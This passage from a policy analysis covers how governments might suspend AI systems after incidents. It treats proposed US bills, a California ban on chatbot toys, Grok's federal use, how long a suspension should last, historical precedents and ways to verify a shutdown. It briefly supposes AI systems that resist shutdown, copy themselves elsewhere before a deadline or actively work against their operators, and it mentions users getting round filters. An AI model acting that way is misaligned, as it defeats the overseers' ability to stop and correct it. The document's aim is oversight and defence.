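Even if B's model meets the definition, B can probably still sell it. The order would bind A, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them in the suspended activity. A former customer working alone is none of these, and the bill's penalties apply only to those whom the order binds. The Secretary could issue a separate order against B, but only if B's model exceeded the compute threshold and itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Distilled models are often small, so many would fall below the threshold. The extension therefore mainly restricts A and its partners. To cover B, Congress would have to bind anyone who knowingly offers a derived model.

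Whether B's model belongs in the class depends on the fault. In this example it probably does, because A's model had filters and B may have copied the skill without them. If the fault had been in A's browsing tool, B's model would not have inherited it, and the Secretary should switch the extension off. Regulators could check whether B's model has the fault by running the requests that caused the incident on it.

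### Chatbots in toys

California has enacted a moratorium that defines the banned class by both use and user group. *SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot until January 1, 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16, and a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The ban should take effect in January 2027, the usual date for a California law signed in September, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

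The narrowness of the toy bill, SB 867, probably helped it pass. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to DLA Piper (2025), he objected that the rule was so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots. The toy bill covered children under 18 when it first passed the Senate, according to Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe*, but was later narrowed to children under 16. The Assembly approved it by 74 votes to 1, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla reported, although California Legislature's *SB 867 (Padilla)* lists the state's retailers among the bill's opponents.

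The class does not match the incidents behind it very well. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes toys that gave children explicit sexual advice and told them how to find knives and matches at home, and it describes Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. Setzer's chatbot was not in a toy, so the ban would not have covered it, and children can still talk to the same kind of chatbot on a phone. The toys' bad advice depended little on a lasting relationship. A toy that forgets each conversation could give the same advice, but it may fall outside the definition.

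Manufacturers might also avoid the ban by selling a plain stuffed animal that "speaks" through an app on a parent's phone. A court would then have to decide whether the toy includes the chatbot. A well-tested toy would still be banned, because the law offers no way to prove that a product is safe. If the main worry is dangerous advice, a ban on toys that fail a test for it would match the harm more closely. But the state would first have to write the test, and the moratorium is partly meant to give lawmakers time to set such standards.

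### Grok in federal agencies

The US government can also stop using a system itself without banning anyone else from using it. In September 2025, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, announced a deal offering Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency (GSA, 2025). After the sexualised images appeared, *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* argued that agencies should stop using Grok until they had completed a full safety review. Its author, J.B. Branch, works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had been making the same request since August 2025, according to its *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*.

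This boundary is attractive because it needs no new law. Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* points out that White House budget office guidance already directs agencies to discontinue an AI system when they cannot properly reduce its risks. The government also knows which of its offices use Grok, so the order would be easy to enforce. Branch adds that federal use gives a product legitimacy, and that a model with weak controls should not handle sensitive government data, particularly when the Defense Department was planning to bring Grok into its networks.

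But the halt would have done little for the people in the pictures, because members of the public made those images on X and would have kept their access. A federal suspension would protect government data and put some commercial pressure on xAI. Those are reasonable aims, but officials should not present such an order as a remedy for the original harm.

Branch expects the objection that other models have flaws too, and replies that their risks do not excuse Grok's failures. That is a good answer for a customer, who can drop one supplier without investigating the rest, but a weaker one for a regulator with power over the whole market.

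Even when the government acts as a customer, its decision to stop using a product can be challenged in court. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA (2026) removed the company from its purchasing list. A federal judge paused the directive a month later, and GSA restored Anthropic's access. The directive excluded a whole company, whereas Branch proposed suspending one product pending a review of a documented failure. The narrower order would be easier to defend because officials could cite the evidence for it and say what the review had to find.

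### Exemptions

Most broad halts need exemptions. The July drilling order let companies keep producing oil from existing wells and close or repair wells. It also exempted emergency work, including BP's relief wells, even though their blowout preventers were among those that had shown problems. Those wells were the best hope of stopping the leak permanently. An exemption is easiest to justify when the exempt activity helps to end the incident.

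Safety research on a suspended AI system often meets that standard, because investigators have to run the system to find the fault. The FRONTIER Act's definition of deployment excludes access given to others mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so an order that suspended only deployment would not affect outside testers. A company could abuse this exemption by classifying large numbers of customers as testers. Research can also be the source of the danger, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in. An exemption should therefore name the researchers, limit their number and require them to work in an environment that the system cannot leave.

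Defence against attacks is harder to separate from what the regulator wants to stop. A security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same software, and the model's maker cannot see what either does with the answer. Nearly every company has a network to defend, so almost anyone could claim an exemption that covers any defensive purpose. The government's approach to Mythos 5, a list of approved organisations, is safer because the maker can check it. But it favours organisations with good contacts in government, and small hospitals and town councils may need the help more.

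Essential services have the strongest claim to an exemption, but they are also the hardest to define. The US government has long counted sixteen sectors as critical infrastructure, including food, finance, communications and commercial buildings, and exempting them all would leave little to suspend. A better test is whether people would be hurt if a particular task stopped this week. A hospital's drug-checking system might pass this test, but the hospital's marketing assistant would not. The AI Kill Switch Act, the other bill before the US House of Representatives, would have officials consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it lists moving the work to a backup system as one measure. A service that has a backup needs an exemption only for as long as it takes to switch.

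Regulators can use the decision rule to test whether an exemption is worth having. In the earlier example, an order prevented $11.4 million of expected harm a week and cost $10 million. Suppose, again for illustration, that hospitals account for 2% of the harm prevented and 30% of the cost. Exempting them gives up about $0.2 million of protection and saves $3 million. Suppose instead that the order has a loose exemption for defence, and the users who claim it account for 60% of the harm prevented and 40% of the cost. The order then prevents less than $4.6 million of harm a week and still costs $6 million, so the regulator should tighten the exemption or drop the order. Officials can spot this problem early if they require every exempt user to register, and if they publish the share of normal use that continues under each exemption.

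## Setting how long the suspension lasts

After choosing the class and the exemptions, a regulator has to decide how the suspension will end. There are three basic designs:

- a fixed term, which ends on a date named in the order;
- an open term, which ends when someone meets stated conditions;
- a short renewable term, which lapses after some weeks unless officials make a fresh finding that the danger persists.

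A fixed term can end too early or too late, because nobody knows in advance how long an investigation will take. A dangerous class could return to the market before the investigation is finished, or a safe class could stay suspended after it. California's ban on chatbots in toys will end on January 1, 2031, whatever researchers learn before then, unless the legislature changes the law. A fixed term does let companies know how long to plan for. The second drilling order of 2010 addressed only the risk of lasting too long. It was due to end on November 30, but Interior Secretary Ken Salazar could lift it sooner, and he did so in October.

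The main risk of a suspension with no end date is that it keeps a safe class of systems off the market. Officials have to act to end it, so it continues if they are busy or nervous. The orders against Fable 5 and Cruise both had no end date, and California never lifted the one against Cruise. An open term can fit the danger better than any fixed date if the conditions for lifting the suspension are clear, but the suspension can become permanent if they are vague.

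A suspension with a short renewable term ends unless officials renew it. The main risk is that a dangerous class of systems returns to use because officials missed a deadline or could not assemble the evidence in time. Officials may also renew out of habit, which makes the suspension open-ended in practice and adds paperwork.

### The sequence in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, one of the two bills before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses short renewable terms: 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for the final order that may replace it after a full finding, and up to 90 days for each renewal. If the company has asked for a hearing, the provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the Secretary of Commerce decides the case, whichever comes first. The Secretary may renew a final order as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts,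 and the company can challenge each one in court.

A model could therefore be offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second full finding. The company could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. Even if the company had not met the order's criteria, the Secretary would have to lift the order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects the company if the criteria turn out to be badly chosen.

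The 45-day limit is strict. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts, and could not issue a final order after the provisional one had lapsed. These rules would prevent a string of provisional orders that no court can review. But a Secretary who missed the deadline by a day would have to let the model return, however dangerous it was. A short extension that only a judge could grant would reduce this risk.

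The rule on renewals is weaker, because the new finding has to show that the danger persists but not that the investigation has made progress. If investigators learn nothing in 90 days, the Secretary can cite the same evidence again. It would help if officials had to state in each renewal what investigators tried, what they found and what they will do next. Officials would be tempted to copy the last finding, especially in a moratorium, where thirty developers would need thirty findings every 90 days, or about 120 a year.

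An order under the AI Kill Switch Act, the other bill before the US House of Representatives, would have no expiry date and need no renewal, and the bill does not specify when the Secretary of Homeland Security must lift it. If a company repaired its model on day 61, just after the deadline for going to court, it would have no way under the bill to ask for the order to end. The bill requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, so the company could argue that this one no longer was, but it would first have to find a court willing to hear the case.

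### How long investigators need

Suppose, for illustration, that investigators find the cause of an incident at a constant rate of 0.1 per week. In other words, they have roughly a 10% chance of finding it in any week if they have not found it already. With a rate of *r* per week, the chance of success within *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−*r* × *t*).

The chance that the cause is known is 47% by day 45 and 85% by day 135. So the Secretary would have to decide on a final order without knowing the cause more than half the time, and on the first renewal about one time in seven.

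The suspension may slow the search, because some faults appear only when real users give a system unusual tasks, and a switched-off system produces no new failures to study. If 60% of the useful evidence came from live use, the rate would fall to 0.04 per week. Investigators might instead start at the full rate by working from saved records, then slow down as they ran out of leads. The table shows both cases.

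| Assumption | Found by day 45 | By day 135 | By day 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at 0.1 per week | 47% | 85% | 96% |
| Suspension cuts the rate to 0.04 | 23% | 54% | 72% |
| Rate starts at 0.1 and halves every seven weeks | 38% | 58% | 62% |

At a rate of 0.04, investigators would need 48 weeks to reach the 85% they would otherwise have reached by day 135. In the last row, the chance never rises above 64%, however long the suspension lasts. A designer can keep gathering evidence during the suspension by having engineers run the system in a sealed environment, or by letting a small group of monitored users keep using it. Saved records of how the model ran would help explain old failures but would not produce new ones.

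Assuming a constant rate of success also makes renewals look too promising. After 135 days without success, it still implies a 72% chance of finding the cause in the next 90. But a long failure suggests that the investigators' methods don't work. Suppose that at the start there was an 80% chance that their methods would work at the rate of 0.1 per week, and a 20% chance that they would never work. After 135 days without success, the chance that the methods work has fallen to 37%, and the chance of finding the cause in the next 90 days is only 27%. The regulator should then change the method before extending the suspension.

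### The pause on gain-of-function research

On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give organisms new or stronger properties. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. It followed a series of accidents at government laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that none of these accidents involved the kind of experiment the government paused.

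The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Scientists could not meet this condition themselves, although agency heads could exempt urgent work. Two symposia, a risk assessment and a report by the government's biosecurity advisers took 19 months, and turning that work into policy took another 19. The White House published guidance in January 2017, but each department had to set up its own review process before it could fund the research again. The health department did so on December 19, 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended the pause for its grants with *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). No other department wrote a review policy, so the pause stayed in force for them.

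The consultants who carried out the risk assessment found that human error was the largest source of danger. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) report in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to a laboratory's exhaust fan alarm than the fan was to fail. But because nobody had kept adequate records of accidents, the consultants had to take most of their error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and could estimate only relative risks. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that $5 million a year would fill many of the gaps in the data. The government could have begun collecting the missing data in the first months of the pause.

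The pause ended once a new review procedure was in place, and nobody had to show that the research was safe. The health department reviewed only four proposals under that procedure over the next seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth.

Other halts to this research have also overrun. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop certain experiments for 60 days but resumed them only after a year. In May 2025 an executive order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". It gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts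 for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

The policy, which NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes as a ban on federal funding, came out almost 15 months after the order. The deadline had little force because nothing happened when the office missed it. If funding had been set to resume automatically on day 121, officials would have had a strong reason to finish on time, but missing the deadline would have let the research resume without the new safeguards.

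### The restriction on silicone breast implants

In January 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies to stop selling silicone gel breast implants while it reviewed new safety information, including reports of autoimmune disease. In April it replaced this moratorium with a restriction that lasted until November 2006. FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline* explains that no company had supplied enough data for approval. Women who needed reconstruction or a replacement implant could still get one by joining a study, but women who wanted larger breasts for cosmetic reasons could not.

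Research during the restriction mostly failed to confirm that the implants caused the diseases people feared, according to EBSCO's *Silicone breast implant cases*. RAPS's *US Regulators Approve Fourth Breast Implant Product* notes that the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, found the implants safe in 1999. They remained restricted for seven more years because approval required each company to show that its own product was safe and effective, which included showing how often it ruptured and what happened when it did.

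Answering that question took years of following patients, and the FDA did not authorise the main studies until June 1998 and August 2000. The restriction had been in place for more than six years before the first could start. It had also cut off some of the necessary evidence, because there were no new American cosmetic patients to study, though researchers could still follow women who already had implants.

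FDA's *Breast Implant Questions and Answers* (2006) reports that, among first-time cosmetic patients who had regular scans, 0.5% of those with Mentor implants had a rupture within three years, and 2.7% of those with Allergan implants had one within four. Many women in the studies needed further surgery. In 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 7 to 2 for Mentor's implants and 5 to 4 against Allergan's. The agency approved both the next year, limited cosmetic use to women aged 22 and over, and required large follow-up studies.

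The FDA therefore lifted the restriction on the strength of the companies' clinical data, years after the original fear had faded. Still, it had some reason to want the data first, because a maker has less to lose by leaving research unfinished once its product is back on sale. Mentor later enrolled more than 40,000 women in its large follow-up study, but FDA's *Mentor MemoryGel* reports three-year data for only 21% of them.

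### The value of waiting

The best argument for a long suspension is that a regulator can lift an order later but may be unable to undo the harm from lifting it too soon. Waiting is most valuable when that harm would be irreversible and the regulator expects useful new information.

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cause $1 billion of irreversible harm soon after the class returns. The suspension costs $10 million a week, and tests will show in four weeks whether the fault exists. Lifting the suspension now has an expected cost of $50 million, while waiting for the tests costs $40 million, so the regulator should wait. If the regulator could detect the harm and stop it after the first $100 million, the expected cost of lifting the suspension would fall to $5 million. It would then be better to let the class return and monitor it closely.

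The speed of the investigation matters just as much. If investigators find the answer at a rate of *r* per week, the average wait is 1/*r* weeks. In the example with irreversible harm, waiting is worthwhile only if the average wait is under five weeks, so the rate must be above 0.2. At a rate of 0.1, the average wait would be ten weeks and cost $100 million, twice the expected harm. A regulator can justify a long suspension only if more information would be useful and someone is likely to find it soon.

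Critics of drug regulation have long argued that officials wait too long because the public blames them more for accidents than for lost benefits. A patient injured by an approved drug can appear on the evening news, but few people hear about a patient who would have recovered with a drug still under review. An official who noticed only half the lost benefits in the example would act as if the suspension cost $5 million a week, and would accept an average wait of ten weeks instead of five.

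Companies would not necessarily choose a better end date. They lose revenue during a suspension, while other people may suffer most of the harm after it ends, so companies have a reason to return too early. A regulator can reduce its own bias towards waiting by publishing an estimate of the suspension's weekly cost at each renewal, and by having someone who did not issue the original order make the decision.

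### Do expiry dates work?

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that laws that expire unless legislators renew them are especially useful against newly recognised risks. People often overestimate these risks at first, and politicians may be unable to resist the pressure to act. An expiry date lets them act at once while leaving time for the alarm to fade and better evidence to arrive.

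Gersen also expects temporary laws to make companies more honest, because legislators can punish a company that hides information when the law comes up for renewal. The same should apply to a suspension, since a developer that concealed records during the first 45 days would have a harder time opposing a final order.

These benefits depend on legislators using what they learn. Gersen describes a tax credit for employers that Congress extended and then made permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But Congress has let other temporary laws end, including a ban on some assault weapons. Companies may also put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to expire. A developer might wait out a single 90-day suspension instead of retraining its model, but the possibility of renewal gives it a reason to start retraining.

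Kysar (2011) disputes the main claim for expiry dates, arguing that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt takes a middle position in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of research on US state laws: expiry dates work best when people believe the law could really lapse and when renewal is an active choice. Without these conditions, the dates become symbolic.

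All this work concerns legislation, and it probably overstates the benefits for suspension orders. A majority of legislators must vote again to renew a law, but under the FRONTIER Act one Secretary could renew an order by signing a new finding. Court review makes up for some of this difference if judges look closely at whether the finding is really new.

### When the model changes before the order ends

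AI developers replace their models often, so an order can stay in force after the model it suspends has become obsolete. If a company releases a new main model every four months, a model suspended for 135 days will be out of date when it returns. The company may prefer to retire it and stop helping investigators, who might then never learn whether its successor has the same fault.

A successor trained from scratch could fall outside the FRONTIER Act's default coverage of modified and derived models, even if the company used the same data and methods that caused the fault. The Secretary could amend the order to name the new model. The longer the order lasts, the more such successors there will be, and the more repaired versions it may keep offline unnecessarily.

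A renewal is a good time to correct the list of suspended models. Engineers could repeat the requests that caused the incident on every model the company then sells, and the Secretary could release the models without the fault and add any that have it. Describing the dangerous property in the order, as well as naming the product, also helps. The biosecurity advisers proposed a similar change during the gain-of-function pause, which had named three kinds of virus. They recommended reviewing any experiment likely to produce a highly transmissible and highly virulent human pathogen, whatever virus the scientists started with.

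By the first renewal, another developer may also have released an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability. The suspended model would be no safer, but keeping it offline would prevent much less harm because anyone who wanted that ability could download the new model.

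## Carrying out the suspension

Signing an order does not switch anything off. For a hosted model, the developer and the regulator still have six things to do, in roughly this order:

1. The developer saves the evidence: the weights, safeguards, settings and logs.
2. It warns the users whom a sudden loss would hurt most.
3. Those users move to a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.
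4. The developer cuts off access, including through cloud companies and other partners.
5. It confirms to the regulator what is off and since when.
6. The regulator checks.

Saving evidence comes first because a hurried repair can destroy it. DZone, a trade site for programmers, advises teams to save the model's hidden instructions and settings and freeze the logs of the sessions involved before restoring an earlier version. Some evidence, such as the text an agent was working from, disappears unless the developer has arranged to record it. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal, reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence, before anyone tries to interpret the event.

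Routine deletion can also destroy evidence. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks. If a company deletes such records on day 31, those from the week of the incident will be gone before a 45-day provisional order ends. An order should therefore stop routine deletion at once. The Kill Switch bill's duty to preserve evidence would begin only once officials had issued an order, and it does not mention safeguards, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute.

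### Graduated measures

O'Brien and colleagues proposed five kinds of measure that a developer could combine, with full removal as the most severe. The Kill Switch bill has a similar set of graduated measures.

| Kind of measure | Example | Nearest measure in the bill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block some accounts, or admit only an approved list | Suspend an account or user | Attackers open new accounts or take over approved ones |
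| Limits on frequency | Allow fewer prompts per hour | Throttle the model or access to it | One answer may be enough to do serious harm |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter dangerous answers | Disable or restrict a capability | Users find ways around the filter |
| Limits on uses | Bar high-stakes applications or web browsing | Suspend a pattern of use | The developer often can't see what a request is for |
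| Full removal | Withdraw the model or cut its power | Stop or shut down the model | Harmless uses stop too |

A regulator does not have to try the mildest measure first. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to defeat another company's filters and obtain a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its approved customers connected but removes the model for everyone, because the attackers could break into approved accounts.

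Some measures have to take effect automatically. In another hypothetical case, the developer's system cuts off all but essential users when more than 3% of answers are unsatisfactory. A few hours later, while the chief executive is asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down completely, which is possible only if the company has given someone that authority beforehand. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as agents that interact too fast for people to follow. For a system that actively works against its operators, it recommends escalating measures, with officials authorising each step, because such a system can adapt to each measure.

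The Kill Switch bill is weaker on milder measures than it first appears. Companies would have to be able to suspend particular users or shut down a model, but the officials who write the rules would only have to "consider" requiring the other milder measures. A company that had never built a way to disable web browsing alone could not do so within hours of an order, and officials might then shut down the whole model.

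Two weeks after the June 2026 shutdown, the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to an approved list under the same export law. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, therefore overstates the problem in arguing that the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. But an approved list would have been far more useful on the first day.

### Plans and exercises

Developers have been slow to turn such ideas into working procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy promised to develop incident procedures, including restricting access in an emergency, instead of describing existing ones. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still calls for response plans tested in operation, with separate versions for developers, the businesses that use their models, and regulators. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency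 Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests vetting outside experts in advance so that a company can call on them to help repair a model.

Most of the published tests are tabletop exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a US exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members while criminals exploited a fictional government-backed model. Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

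A discussion can show that nobody knows who decides, but to learn how long a hospital needs to change systems, a developer would have to switch off a model for a few volunteer customers and time their recovery.

### What a sudden shutdown breaks

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, running sessions failed with errors and new requests went to a weaker model, according to The State of AI, an industry site. Companies that bought access through Amazon's cloud service lost it too. A failed session matters little to someone asking a question, but an agent moving customer records between two databases could leave half of them in each. An order should let agents reach a safe stopping point unless they are doing harm at that moment.

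A fallback can fail as well. An older model may accept less text at once, so some requests that used to work will be too long for it. It may also have the same fault as the suspended model, and in O'Brien and colleagues' second hypothetical case the developer refuses to bring back earlier models until it has tested them. In a moratorium, many users will have to return to ordinary software or manual work, if they still have people who know how to do the job.

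Developers can come under pressure to restore a model too early if their contracts promise a minimum level of service or a quick repair. O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency exceptions in these contracts, agreed refunds, and perhaps a shared fund like those shipowners use to insure one another. A customer's contract offers little protection against a government-ordered suspension, because the order overrides it.

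The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been studying, testing or piloting the model when the suspension took effect (quoted in CXM, 2026). Hospitals usually run pilots alongside their normal procedures, so these hospitals probably lost less than if they had come to rely on the model. Security teams were more exposed, because a team that loses its model during an attack cannot wait for a replacement. In the open letter against the suspension, security leaders argued that it took the best tools away from defenders while their adversaries were advancing (described in CorSummit, 2026).

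### How much notice to give

Past notice periods range from hours to months. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and its customers had almost no warning. Kreitmeir and Raschky record that Italy's block on ChatGPT became public on a Friday and took effect the next day. The Italian regulator could probably have allowed more time, because most of its complaints were about long-standing practices. European authorities can give a company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw a system. Makers of chatbot toys in California had more than three months.

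The decision rule can help set the notice period. In the earlier example, an order prevented $11.4 million of expected harm a week, or about $1.6 million a day. Suppose two days' notice would save users $5 million in disruption. The delay would allow about $3.3 million in expected harm, so giving notice is worthwhile. But if people rush to misuse the system before it closes and double its expected harm, those two days add another $5.4 million in harm, and an immediate shutdown is better. These figures are illustrative.

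Advance notice is most dangerous when the harm is deliberate. Attackers can finish attacks already under way, and customers can save millions of the system's answers to train another model. A company that has already hidden evidence can use the time to hide more. Notice is also a bad idea if the system resists shutdown, because it could copy itself elsewhere before the deadline.

The regulator can still warn some people privately. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers contact safety-critical customers first. A hospital, for example, might get six hours' confidential warning while the public gets none. Companies whose systems are suspended also need a technical description of the fault before attackers see one. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way, telling the affected companies before they tell the public.

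### Users who connect from abroad

Use can continue during a suspension in three main ways: users reach a blocked service through another country, people keep running open-weight copies, and foreign suppliers go on selling. Even a modest amount of continued use can determine whether a suspension is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an order that removed 60% of the harm was worthwhile, but one that removed 50% was not.

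The best evidence on the first leak, users getting around the ban, comes from Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023. Some users turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of search interest on the first working day of the block. The increase faded over the next three days. They also estimated that use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where a user is, rose by about 9% that week. Use of Tor's ordinary entry points, which are easier to block, barely changed.

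None of this shows how many people got back into ChatGPT. Searches may have faded because people had found a way in or had given up. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reports a VPN seller's estimate that Italian traffic rose 400%, but this is weaker evidence because the seller gained from the publicity. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. They point out that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so a national block probably stops more business use than private use.

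A developer can make a regional suspension harder to evade by checking where an account was opened, its phone number and its payment details, as well as the user's apparent location. These checks catch existing customers better than new ones, who can give false details. A worldwide shutdown prevents this kind of evasion completely, but few regulators can order one.

### Open-weight copies and the limits of recalls

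Car recalls show how hard it is to reach a product that people already have. Carmakers know who bought their cars, the law requires them to write to the owners, and the repair is free. Even so, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that owners had brought in only 60% of the vehicles recalled by major carmakers between 2014 and 2018 by the fifth quarter of each recall. Other counts cover different recalls and periods, so they don't form a trend:

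| Vehicles | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| Passenger vehicles recalled in 2018, as reported in 2021 (GAO, the US Congress's audit office) | 69% |
| Vehicles recalled in 2021, by March 2025 (Recall Masters, a company that sells recall services) | 64% |
| Vehicles recalled in 2025, by February 2026 (CarPro, citing the same company) | 50% |

Almost 10 million vehicles recalled in 2021 were still unrepaired about four years later, though some had probably been scrapped. Repair rates are much lower for older vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, gives averages of 83% for newer vehicles and 44% for those five to ten years old.

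Recalls of consumer goods work much less well, because the maker seldom knows who has the products. In 2017 the US consumer-safety regulator said that consumers themselves had returned about 6% of recalled products or had them repaired. Many people probably throw a cheap product away without telling anyone, so the share still in use is probably lower than the remaining 94%.

The developer of a hosted model can repair or remove it centrally, but can't do this to copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Issuing a repaired version and a warning will work for businesses that want a safe product, but not for people who prefer the old version.

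Cloud companies give regulators a second point of control. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI services, including those built on open models, run on cloud companies' machines. These companies could check the identity of new customers who rent, for example, more than 1,000 chips for three months, and set up a direct line for police and regulators to report a dangerous service. These measures would stop large operators but miss a criminal who runs a small model on a few private machines, so the regulator also has to protect the likely targets, for instance by helping hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

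In the European exercises, a rival open-weight model with the same abilities appeared halfway through, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. A regulator who expects this should decide in advance whether the order's benefits would still outweigh its burdens.

### Suppliers in other countries

A foreign developer has little reason to obey an order from a country where it has no office or assets, and it may gain the customers that domestic companies lose. Countries that grounded the 737 MAX could also keep foreign airlines from flying it in their airspace, but an AI service is harder to stop at the border because it reaches users without anything physical crossing it.

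The regulator therefore has to act through domestic companies. It can order cloud companies and app stores to drop the service, payment firms to stop handling subscriptions, and internet providers to block the website, although users can get around the block with a VPN. Barring domestic businesses from using the suspended class of systems may work better, because businesses have more to lose than private users and keep records that inspectors can check.

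Cooperation with other governments would close more of the gap. Officials in the European exercises found negotiating during the crisis too slow and wanted arrangements they could activate quickly. An agreement made beforehand could commit each country to pass on a suspension order and the technical evidence within a day, and to decide within a week whether to issue its own order.

### Checking that the systems are off

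Under the Kill Switch bill, the government would have to verify a company's confirmation through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. These methods rely on the company to very different degrees, since the company itself produces the operating data. The bill also excuses a breach caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it. Fable 5 was off for only 18 days, so a company could mistakenly leave a model partly running throughout a suspension of that length without breaking the law. Congress should shorten the 30-day period to a day or two for emergency orders.

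The cheapest independent check is to try to use the system. Officials can open ordinary accounts under names the developer won't recognise and send requests from several regions, both directly and through resellers. A company could keep running the suspended model under another name, so officials also need questions that the model answers differently from its replacement, and they should collect its answers before the shutdown.

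The number of tests matters. If 2% of the ways to reach the model still work, the chance that *n* random tests find at least one of them is

1 − 0.98^*n*.

With 20 tests the chance is only 33%, but with 150 it is 95%. An official could run 150 tests in an afternoon.

Such tests can't detect internal use, so the regulator also needs evidence from inside the developer. Cloud companies can report how much computing power the developer is using, and a sharp fall after the order would suggest that it has complied. Steady use wouldn't prove a breach, because the developer may be training another model on the machines that the suspension freed up. Inspectors would then have to check which model files the machines had loaded. They should also be able to interview engineers without managers present, and staff need a confidential way to report a breach.

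Carrying out a suspension takes technical staff. Officials in the European exercises had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on what its developer chose to share. They saw public funding and government contracts as a way to get more information. A government could now require access for inspectors in those contracts, though that would not cover a company that sells nothing to the state.

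## Setting and testing the conditions for lifting

The lifting conditions in a suspension order can be of four kinds.

| Condition | Evidence that would meet it | Who should judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators have found the cause | They can make the failure happen, and stop it by changing one thing | Investigators independent of the developer and of the office that approved the system | They may stop at the first cause they find |
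| The developer has fixed the fault | The version going back on sale withstands the original failure and variations the developer has not seen | Outside testers | The repair may cover only the known failure |
| The risk is below a stated level | Enough trials without an incident | Statisticians with access to the raw records | The trials may not resemble real use |
| Monitoring would catch a recurrence | Staff notice staged failures within a set time | The regulator's inspectors | Monitoring limits harm but does not prevent the first case |

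A regulator rarely needs all four. A well-understood repair can justify a return with less statistical proof, and good containment can make up for not knowing the cause. The 737 MAX, the Boeing 787 and the drug natalizumab were each allowed back on the basis of a different combination.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The conditions for the 737 MAX were mainly about repairs. The FAA (2020) listed seven safety issues and required a correction for each. Three concerned MCAS, the software that had pushed down the noses of both aircraft that crashed:

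- MCAS had relied on one sensor. Boeing made it compare two, and stay off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It had started again after the pilots corrected it. It now acts only once each time the sensors show the nose too high.
- Its repeated commands had added up until the pilots could not counter them. The new software stops while they still have enough control to raise the nose.

The other corrections dealt with a warning message missing from some aircraft, a computer fault that could move the tail in a similar way, the calibration of repaired sensors, and the crew's response. The FAA no longer let safe flight depend on how quickly pilots carried out an emergency procedure after a foreseeable failure, as it had in its lesser measure of November 2018.

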